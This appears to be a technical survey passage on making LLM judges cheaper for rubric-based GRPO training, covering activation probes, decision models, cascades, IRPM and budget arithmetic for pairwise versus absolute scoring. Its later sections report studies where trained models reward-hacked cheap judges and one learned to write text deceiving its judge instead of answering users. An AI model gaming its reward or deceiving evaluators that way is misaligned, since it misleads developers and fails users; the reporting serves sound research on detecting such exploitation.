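The cost of judging is the number of calls multiplied by the price per call. A developer can reduce the number of calls with tournaments or group rankings, or reduce the price by using a cheaper judge. Judging eight responses on seven criteria, with one call per criterion for each response, takes 56 calls. If the cheaper judge costs a tenth as much per call, those 56 calls cost the same as 5.6 calls to the expensive judge, and the developer still gets a verdict on every criterion.

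Much of the price of a judge call is for text that the judge writes but the training system doesn't use. A developer can avoid this by using a classifier that reads a small model's internal activations, or a decision model, which returns only probabilities. A developer can also keep a judge that writes, but train it on comparisons so that it can score responses one at a time.

### A classifier on a small model's activations

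When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use these numbers to judge responses. They give a small model the question, the response and one criterion. The model reads this prompt once and writes nothing. A classifier then takes the activations of the last token at one layer, h, and computes the probability that the response meets the criterion:

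P(met) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier learns w and b from examples, and the language model doesn't change. Researchers call such a classifier a **probe**. The reward is the weighted average of the probabilities for all the criteria, so it can give different scores to responses that would tie on yes-or-no verdicts.

Small models judge much better with a probe than with written verdicts. On a fixed set of answers to science questions, Xie and colleagues measured how well several judges reproduced GPT-4o's verdicts, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.443 with written verdicts and 0.835 with a probe. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 questions, but fine-tuning the model on such verdicts raised its written score only to 0.708. A probe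 fitted to just 100 questions reached 0.805.

### The probe as a training reward

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on science questions, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o graded the trained models' answers against rubrics. The agreement figures in the table come from the fixed set of answers, and those probes learned from more examples than the probes used in the GRPO runs.

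| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained model's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe produced the best model. By the same point in training, it had used 2.33 hours of judging time, while the 8B judge that wrote its verdicts had used 24.98 hours, or 10.7 times as much. The difference in model size would account for a factor of nearly five, and most of the rest probably comes from the probe not writing out verdicts.

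The whole run was only 21 per cent shorter, at 8.9 hours instead of 11.2, because judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of each step was the same with either judge.

Fitting the probe required 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43. At the same price per verdict, it would cost about $580 to have GPT-4o judge every criterion in the earlier example of a 500-step run, which needs 896,000 verdicts.

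The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because they were trained on examples from GPT-4o, which also graded the final models. The 8B judge with written verdicts had no such training. Two other checks suggest that the training improved the model. In a blind test, members of the research team preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 72 of 100 questions, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5 to 38.8 per cent. But both checks compare it with the untrained model, so they don't show that the probe was a better judge than the 8B judge.

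Probes did not do better in general, either. At 8B, the probe agreed with GPT-4o on the fixed answers far more often than written verdicts did, but it produced a worse model. Choosing the judge with the highest agreement would have meant using the one that trained the worst model. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many responses nearly the maximum reward, which left GRPO with little difference between rewards to learn from.

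A developer may also need new examples for each subject. A probe fitted to science questions scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe fitted to medical questions.

### Decision models

A **decision model** takes a text and a list of questions with permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It can judge a whole rubric in one request. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on the same 1,021 texts they gave the LLM judges. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and the Decider $0.02, and output is free for both.

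The table compares each decision model with three LLM judges on nine datasets, for 27 comparisons per model. Human verdicts on all the texts served as the standard. The accuracy rows are for LLM judges that assessed one criterion per call.

| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges' cost, one criterion per call | 29 to 325 times as much | 32 to 357 times as much |
| LLM judges' cost, whole rubric per call | 16 to 182 times as much | 18 to 200 times as much |
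| Decision model significantly more accurate | 4 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| LLM judge significantly more accurate | 4 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| No significant difference | 19 of 27 | 14 of 27 |

The LLM judges also took 5 to 350 times as long. However, in 11 of Jev's 19 comparisons with no significant difference in accuracy, the data were too imprecise to rule out a gap of more than five points.

In the earlier example, with 1,000-token responses and 600 tokens of other text, whole-rubric judging uses about 205 million input tokens over 16,000 groups. That would cost about $9 with Jev and $4 with the Decider, compared with $202 for Luna when it returns a score for each criterion. Rate limits could matter more than price. Perplexity allowed 10 requests per second, so judging the 256 responses in one training step would take at least 26 seconds.

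The two kinds of judge sometimes had similar accuracy because both did badly. On a set of learner essays, Jev gave the same level as the human raters 13 per cent of the time, and the LLM judges did so 14 to 30 per cent of the time. The Decider's figure was 47 per cent, close to the 51 per cent for individual raters compared with the average of the others.

These figures may be a poor guide to a judge's value in GRPO. Jev and the LLM judges mostly placed the essays too low, and GRPO cancels out harshness that affects every response to a prompt equally. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't train a model with any of the judges, so we don't know whether a decision model would give a good reward.

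### Passing doubtful cases to an LLM judge

A decision model outputs a confidence level with each verdict, so a developer can keep the confident verdicts and send the other cases to an LLM judge. This is called a **cascade**. It can be more accurate than the LLM judge alone only if the decision model is right on some of the kept cases where the LLM judge would have been wrong. Suppose the developer keeps 60 of the decision model's 100 verdicts, and 51 of them are right. If the LLM judge would have got 50 of those 60 right, the cascade is one percentage point more accurate than the LLM judge alone. The other 40 cases don't affect the difference, because the LLM judge decides them either way.

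In practice, the LLM judges rarely corrected confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets and checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on them. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0 per cent of the time, while independent errors would have matched about 50 per cent of the time. They repeated the Decider's confident errors 86.5 per cent of the time.

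Cascades therefore saved money but added little accuracy. With Jev as the first stage, the cascade matched the best LLM judge at less than half that judge's cost on seven of the nine datasets, or on four when the LLM judges read whole rubrics. But its average gain over the best single judge never exceeded 1.5 points on any dataset. The accuracy gains over the best available judge stayed small when the LLM judges were set to reason more, or when the second stage used more expensive models from the same companies.

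In GRPO, a cascade could also add error. If only one of the eight responses in a group goes to the LLM judge, any difference in harshness between the two judges affects the advantages. Sending the whole group to the LLM judge whenever one verdict is doubtful would prevent this, but it would reduce the saving.

### Learning to score from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give each a consistent score, so data for training judges usually consist of pairs. A judge trained on pairs normally has to compare responses during reinforcement learning too, which takes many calls. *IRPM* uses such pairs to train a judge that scores each response separately.

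For each pair, the judge in training evaluates the preferred response several times and, separately, the rejected response the same number of times. Each evaluation is a written critique followed by a score from 0 to 10. An evaluation of the preferred response gets a reward of +1 if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected response gets +1 if its score is below the preferred response's average. GRPO then updates the judge, treating the evaluations of each response as a group.

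Suppose the judge gives the preferred response 8, 7, 5 and 8, an average of 7, and the rejected one 6, 4, 8 and 6, an average of 6. Two evaluations earn −1: the one that gave the preferred response a 5, which is below the rejected response's average, and the one that gave the rejected response an 8, which is above the preferred response's average. The other six earn +1. The judge becomes more likely to write critiques like those that led to the right order. If people had marked the preferred response as "much better", its scores would have to beat the rejected response's average by more than one point, so the 7 would also earn −1.

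In another of the paper's experiments, the reward kept growing as the gap between the two responses' scores widened. The judge then gave increasingly extreme scores until training collapsed. Comparing with the average avoids this, because a larger gap adds no reward once the order is right.

Training on about 21,000 pairs with this method raised Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on four tests of judging from 73.8 to 77.2 per cent. Averaging eight scores per response raised accuracy to 81.4 per cent, close to the best pairwise judge's 81.8 per cent in the comparison. It also cut the share of tied pairs from 8.2 to 0.47 per cent, but took eight times as many calls.

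According to its conference summary, *IRPM* matches the accuracy of strong pairwise methods at a fraction of the cost. But when both kinds of judge used the same 8B model and the same number of evaluations in training, the pairwise judge was 0.9 to 1.9 points more accurate. That loss is small, given that IRPM needs only one call per response.

*IRPM* also tested the judge in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 47.9 to 54.0 per cent with one judgment per response and to 56.6 per cent with four. The four-judgment version did better than RM-R1, a pairwise judge. The exam has known answers, so the result is weak evidence of how the judge would perform on essays or research reports.

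The paper counts 8 evaluations per prompt for its own judge and 32 comparisons for RRM, another pairwise judge, which compares each of eight responses with four others. Comparing every pair once would take only 28 calls and narrow the gap slightly.

The table gives the time for each stage, including an older kind of reward model that outputs a score with no critique.

| Judge | Training the judge | Reinforcement learning | Judging time per step |
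|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only reward model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |
| *IRPM* | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |

Training the *IRPM* judge took 22 hours longer than training RM-R1, but the reinforcement learning took 61 hours less. This saved 39 hours overall on one run, and each further run with the same judge would save another 61. The score-only model was faster still, but it can't produce explanations for its scores or improve them by reasoning longer.

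### When training exploits the judge's errors

All of these judges look promising on fixed sets of responses, but responses change during reinforcement learning, and reward hacking can make a judge's rare errors common. In the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team points out that convincing an LLM judge is often easier than solving the task. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that multiplying how often the model produces a flaw by how often the judge accepts it predicted exploitation, while the judge's accuracy on a fixed set did not.

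In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model in training exploits a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, and a more expensive one, gpt-oss-120b. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with each judge, then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check that judge's verdicts using the same rubrics.

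Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the previous check. The **exploitation rate** is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The true share of wrong credits is probably higher, because a credit isn't counted as wrong if even one panel member accepts it.

| | GPT-4o mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
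| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited a criterion in only about 10 per cent of its medical verdicts. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the credit that the trained model had newly gained. The agreement figure was a poor predictor of this because it averages over all verdicts, and training rewards the model for producing answers that the judge wrongly credits.

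The damage also appeared on HealthBench, where the medical model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at its last check. Larger models exploited GPT-4o mini in much the same way.

When the judges wrongly marked a criterion as met, the response had often met only part of it, such as by giving one of two required facts. In other cases, the response only implied a required statement or covered the right topic without making the required point. Both judges made these kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many as the other judge.

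A developer can look for the turning point without paying for a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, had it write responses, and measured how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, even when the panel's score had started to fall.

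### A stronger judge with an incomplete rubric

A more accurate judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's response to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same judges compared the responses without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent.

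On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's responses improved by 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9 per cent to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. The model therefore scored higher by writing longer responses with more claims, some of them false.

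The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, still helped. Without the rubric, the panel's rating of overall quality fell by 0.95 points in the medical run with gpt-oss-120b and by 2.26 with GPT-4o mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points respectively. Each figure comes from one training run, but the direction was the same in both subjects. A developer who pays for a better judge should probably also put some effort into criteria that penalise mistakes and padding.

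### Judges that reason before scoring

Reasoning makes a judge more expensive, and its benefit may not show up in a fixed test. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges wrote only a score. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then used each judge to train other models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

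| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Which judge gave the trained models high scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Training judge only |
| 14B, score only, with a rubric | 89.7 | Training judge only |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught by gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Training judge only |
| 4B, reasoning, taught by gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Both |
| 8B, reasoning, taught by gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Both |

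An agreement of 100 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce. The 14B judge with a rubric agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than any other judge in the table, yet the models trained with it learned to exploit it. The 4B reasoning judge agreed least, but gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to the models trained with it. Among judges that output only a score, larger ones delayed the exploitation but didn't prevent it.

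Longer reasoning worked better but took more compute. The 8B judge wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning at the lowest setting, 200 at the middle one and 982 at the highest. Only models trained with the judge at its highest setting consistently received high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges ran on 32 GPUs, as many as the researchers used to train the models.

The high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of the best-scoring models and found that it had learned to write text that deceived the judge instead of doing what the user asked. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't stop gpt-oss-120b from rewarding it.

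A different judge, GPT-4.1, also failed to detect the exploitation. It preferred the 8B model's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time on the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard, which put the 8B model ahead of several much stronger ones. Checking a cheap judge against an expensive one can therefore miss exploitation that works on both, so a developer also needs people to read some of the responses.

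A short trial may also miss the problem. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, probably when the models found the deceptive strategy. A model trained with a pairwise reasoning judge also learned to deceive GPT-4.1, and its training took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored responses one at a time.

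## How should a fixed judging budget be divided?

The number of judge calls in a training step is the number of prompts multiplied by the calls per group. A developer who can afford 896 calls per step could use them in any of these ways:

| Use of the calls | Calls per group | Prompts | Rollouts to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response, G = 8 | 8 | 112 | 896 |
| One score per response, G = 16 | 16 | 56 | 896 |
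| Three scores per response, G = 8 | 24 | 37 | 296 |
| Seven criteria judged separately, G = 8 | 56 | 16 | 128 |
| All pairs, G = 4 | 6 | 149 | 596 |
| All pairs, G = 8 | 28 | 32 | 256 |
| All pairs, G = 16 | 120 | 7 | 112 |

The designs with the fewest calls per response also need the most rollouts, so the best choice depends on what a rollout costs.

Doubling the group from 8 to 16 responses raises the number of pairwise comparisons from 28 to 120, while two separate groups of 8 need 56. The other 64 comparisons are between responses in different halves of the large group.

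### The update as a sum over pairs

GRPO compares each reward with the group mean, but the same update can be written as an average over pairs of responses. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, established this. A later paper on choosing which rollouts to finish, *PAIR* (not the judge substitute of the same name), writes out what responses i and j contribute:

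½(rᵢ − rⱼ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the direction to move the model's parameters to make response i more likely. Each pair therefore pushes the model towards its better response and away from its worse one, in proportion to the difference between their rewards.

The formula is exact when the system subtracts the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and doesn't limit how far token probabilities can move. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all the pairs in a group equally, so it doesn't change their relative weights.

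In the earlier example, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the six pairwise differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.3. The three pairs that include the worst response account for 1.0 of the total of 1.2. A judge that recognises the worst response therefore gets the pairs that make up most of the total right, even if it can't order the other three responses. This fits Yu's finding that errors confined to nearly equal flights did little harm.

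Win rates change these weights, because a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Errors on close pairs then matter more.

The second factor, uᵢ − uⱼ, is small when two responses have almost the same text, so comparing them has little effect on the update, whatever the judge decides. But skipping pairs with little expected contrast can bias the update. *PAIR* corrects for this by giving more weight to pairs that its selection rule was less likely to include.

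### More prompts or larger groups?

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, calculate how far the update from B prompts with G responses each will be from the ideal one, on average:

squared error = v₁/B + v₂/(BG) + v₃/(BG(G − 1))

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and the other two from differences between responses to the same prompt. If the total number of rollouts, BG, is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, which increases the first term. They also reduce the third term and leave the second unchanged. The error is smallest when

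G = 1 + √(v₃/v₁)

On five sets of mathematics problems, the ratio v₃/v₁ ranged from 7 to 507 at training step 150, so the best group size ranged from about 4 to 24. Zhou and colleagues had concluded that the best group size depends only on the training data and the model's architecture. Gong and colleagues found that it also changes during training, so their system re-estimates it every 50 steps.

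Groups that are somewhat too large add less error than groups that are too small. If the best size is 8, a group of 12 adds only about a quarter as much error as a group of 4. The exact size may not matter much. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best size was 18, but groups of 8 have only an estimated 4 per cent more error.

The analysis so far assumes that cost is proportional to the number of rollouts, which is true of absolute scoring but not of comparing every pair. The next table uses the GSM8K estimates and extends the formula to include the cost of comparisons, which the paper doesn't do. For each group size, it shows the cost of reaching the same error, relative to the cheapest size in the column.

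| Group size | Absolute scores | All pairs, a call costs 1% of a rollout | All pairs, a call costs 10% of a rollout | All pairs, only calls cost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.20 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 8.66 |

If generating rollouts took no compute, groups of two would be best. 28 comparisons can cover either one group of eight, with eight responses to one prompt, or 28 groups of two, with 56 responses to 28 prompts. Random errors in the comparisons don't change this, because in this simplified update they average out over all the comparisons in a step, however those comparisons are grouped.

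Rollouts cost money, and ordinary GRPO works poorly with groups of two because dividing by the standard deviation gives the two responses advantages of +1 and −1, however close their scores are. The variances for essays or reports may also differ from those for mathematics.

A developer who wants large groups therefore has a reason to prefer absolute scores. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains image generators, chose them partly because the amount of judging grows only in proportion to group size. It still used pairwise preferences to train the judge.

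### The group-size experiment in *ArenaRL*

Zhang and colleagues tested different group sizes on travel planning. The mean win rate was 16.4 per cent before reinforcement learning, 20.8 per cent with groups of two, 32.5 per cent with groups of eight and 41.8 per cent with groups of 16. Half of the increase between groups of eight and 16 came from one-day trips, where the win rate rose from 34.9 to 58.0 per cent. On searches for nearby places, the win rate fell from 69.9 to 66.1 per cent.

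Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a wider pool of candidates, which is more likely to contain an excellent plan. But each step used eight prompts with either group size, so moving from 8 to 16 responses per prompt also doubled the rollouts from 64 to 128 and raised the comparisons from 112 to 240. A fair test would have compared the larger groups with 16 prompts in groups of eight, which also requires 128 rollouts and 224 comparisons. The experiment shows that more data helped, but not that larger groups are the best way to use it.

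### Repeated scores or comparisons?

Once the group size is fixed, extra judge calls can go to pairwise comparisons or repeated scores. The following calculation is new and assumes that the judge's errors are independent.

Let s be the variance of the error in one absolute score. Let c be the variance of the error in one graded comparison, in which the judge estimates how much better one response is than the other. With all pairs, a response's estimated quality is the sum of its measured leads over the others, divided by G. The estimated difference between A and B then counts their direct comparison twice and their comparisons with each of the other G − 2 responses once. Its variance is

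(4c + 2(G − 2)c)/G² = 2c/G

If the same G(G − 1)/2 calls go to repeated scores, each response gets (G − 1)/2 scores on average, and the estimated difference has a variance of 4s/(G − 1). All pairs are therefore more accurate when

c < 2sG/(G − 1)

With equal readings instead of equal calls, each response gets G − 1 scores, and the condition becomes

c < sG/(G − 1)

| Judging a group of eight | Calls | Readings | Variance of the estimated difference |
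|---|---|---|---|
| One score each | 8 | 8 | 2s |
| 3.5 scores each, on average | 28 | 28 | 0.57s |
| Seven scores each | 56 | 56 | 0.29s |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 56 | 0.25c |

Subtracting one separate score from another gives an error variance of 2s. For a group of eight and an equal number of calls, comparisons do better when their error variance c is below 2.29s. They therefore do better even if seeing two responses together doesn't help the judge at all, because each call covers two responses. If the judge instead reads the same number of responses under both methods, the limit falls to 1.14s, so seeing the responses together has to cut the error variance by at least 43 per cent. This second limit is more relevant for long responses, where the text the judge reads accounts for most of the cost.

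Most pairwise judges name only the winner, not the size of the difference. When two responses are nearly equal, a winner-only verdict carries about 64 per cent of the information in a graded one. This lowers the limits to 1.46s at equal calls and 0.73s at equal readings. Whole-number scores also lose information, so the real disadvantage of winner-only verdicts may be smaller.

Some judges are well within these limits. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair is equally far apart, the accuracy figures from Yu's LunarLander test imply that c is about 0.4s for Flash-Lite and 0.2s for Flash. These estimates are rough because the pairs weren't equally far apart. The three small judges that Wang and colleagues tested on RewardBench were less accurate at comparing than at scoring, so c was probably above 2s for them, and repeated scores could be the better choice.

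A developer can estimate both variances from a small sample. Scoring the same responses several times provides an estimate of s. For graded comparisons, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C. The discrepancy has a variance of 3c, so dividing its measured variance by three provides an estimate of c.

### Errors that more calls can't remove

Repeated votes only average out errors that vary between votes. Suppose half of s comes from a fixed bias, such as one towards long answers. With seven scores per response, the estimated difference then has a variance of 1.14s, four times the 0.29s in the table. Comparisons have the same problem, because a judge biased towards long answers will favour them in every match.

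Landesberg's test suggests that fixed errors can be large. Averaging five scores would cut the error variance by 80 per cent if their errors were independent, but it raised GPT-5's accuracy by only three percentage points. Yu's judges also had a fixed disagreement with the simulation. They almost always agreed with it when one of two spacecraft had crashed, but only 62 to 66 per cent of the time when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. More votes would not have corrected for the scoring rule missing from their instructions.

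Averaging two judges' scores doesn't always help, even though the judges may have different biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues' model scored 0.296 on HealthBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.307 with the average of the two. Using both judges doubled the number of calls and gave a worse result than using DeepSeek alone.

The second judge was more useful for identifying doubtful scores. The result rose to 0.347 when the system ignored the roughly 5 per cent of responses on which the judges disagreed most, giving each the mean reward of the others in its group so that its advantage was zero. The improvement over DeepSeek alone is small, given that the comparison is between single training runs.

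### Responses that don't need a judge

An automatic test that takes little compute can remove responses before judging. Jia and colleagues rank only responses with correct final answers. If fewer than two responses in a group pass, the ranking reward is zero and the group needs no judge call.

The saving is greatest for pairwise comparison, because a pair is judged only if both responses pass. If each of eight responses has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing, absolute scoring falls from eight calls to an average of four, and comparing all pairs falls from 28 calls to an average of seven. In practice, some prompts are easier than others, so passes cluster in the same groups and the average number of pairs is higher than seven.

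Li and colleagues' system for robots and smart toys skips both the ranking and the update when every candidate in a group fails a fixed rule. If the first judge, which evaluates reasoning, can't score a candidate, the system skips the later judges and gives that candidate a reward of at most 0.1. This saves calls, but it can penalise a good response because a request failed. Giving the response the group's mean reward, as in *Judging the Judges*, would avoid that.

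A format rule can reduce the number of judge calls needed to compare research reports. Yang and colleagues give an extra point for correct format, so a report that breaks the format can at best tie with the worst correctly formatted report. They don't describe skipping such reports, but if two of eight broke the format, leaving them out would reduce the comparisons from 28 to 15. The update would lose only the distinction between those two reports and any differences in how far they score below the others.

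The saving could be largest early in training. In Zhang and colleagues' research benchmark, the model gave valid answers to only 32 per cent of prompts before reinforcement learning, often because it ran out of room for text. If training responses failed independently at the same rate, a group of eight would average 2.9 valid pairs out of 28, and 22 per cent of groups would have none. After training with tournaments, 99 per cent of answers were valid, so almost none of this saving would remain.

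### Has anyone tested equal budgets?

We found no training study that compares pairwise judging with repeated absolute scoring using the same judge and the same number of calls. Published comparisons of the two methods usually use more calls for pairwise judging, so they can't separate the benefit of comparing responses from the benefit of making more calls.

*Tournament-GRPO* comes closest, because its per-criterion baselines used more calls than comparing all pairs, and one of them, GDPO, did about as well after two epochs. But the baselines used the extra calls to judge different criteria, not to repeat a score.

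*IRPM* also comes close. It uses 32 calls to score each of eight responses four times, but its judge and the pairwise judge were trained differently.

A direct test would use one judge, one rubric and groups of eight responses. For each group, it would compare judging all 28 pairs with giving 28 absolute scores, which takes the same number of judge calls, and with giving 56, which matches the number of times the judge reads a response. Each method would be tested over several training runs.

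### Short answers with a ten-item checklist

Suppose a model writes answers of about 300 tokens, and a rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. With 32 prompts and groups of eight, judging each criterion separately takes 2,560 calls per step, while judging the whole rubric at once takes 256 and can still return all ten verdicts. Whole-rubric judging is a sensible starting point, unless the judge makes many more mistakes this way in a trial.

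If 5 per cent of verdicts are wrong at random, the difference between two responses' scores has a typical error of about one criterion. Taking the majority of three votes would reduce this to about 0.4 criteria and raise the total to 768 calls. The same number of calls could instead cover 96 prompts with one vote each. That would also reduce the error from having too few prompts and responses, so it is probably the better use when generating responses takes little compute.

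A program can check some criteria, such as a word limit or a required heading. If it handles three of the ten, per-criterion judging falls from 80 calls per group to 56. Judging only the criteria most likely to separate the responses could save more calls.

Comparisons are most useful here when the checklist gives every response the same score. Such a group would otherwise contribute nothing to the update, so 28 extra calls can make its eight rollouts usable. In other groups, if 60 per cent of pairs tied, as they did on one set of science prompts, comparing every tied pair would add about 17 calls to the eight already used for scoring. That total of about 25 is close to the 28 needed to compare every pair from the start.

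### Long research reports with no reference answer

Suppose a group has eight reports of 10,000 tokens each, and two are unfinished or break the required format. Comparing every pair of the other six takes 15 calls and 30 readings, or about 300,000 tokens of reports. The same amount of reading would allow five whole-rubric scores for each of the six. Comparing all pairs is more accurate than scoring if c is below 1.2s with graded comparisons, or below about 0.76s if the judge only names a winner. A strong judge may meet either condition, but a developer should check this on a sample of reports before paying for a full run.

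Moderate group sizes also suit report writing. If a comparison costs a tenth as much as producing a report, the GSM8K estimates imply that the total costs for groups of four and eight are within 3 per cent of each other, while groups of 16 cost 28 per cent more. To make training on research reports more efficient, Zhang and colleagues reduced the group size from 16 to 8 and the number of prompts per step from eight to four. This cut each step from 128 rollouts and 240 comparisons to 32 rollouts and 56 comparisons.

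If even 15 comparisons per group cost too much, a small tournament can reduce the number further. Extra money may be better spent on checking claims against their sources than on more comparisons. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tournament rewards don't identify specific factual errors or missing evidence. A judge that can't open the cited pages may prefer a well-written report with false citations in every comparison.
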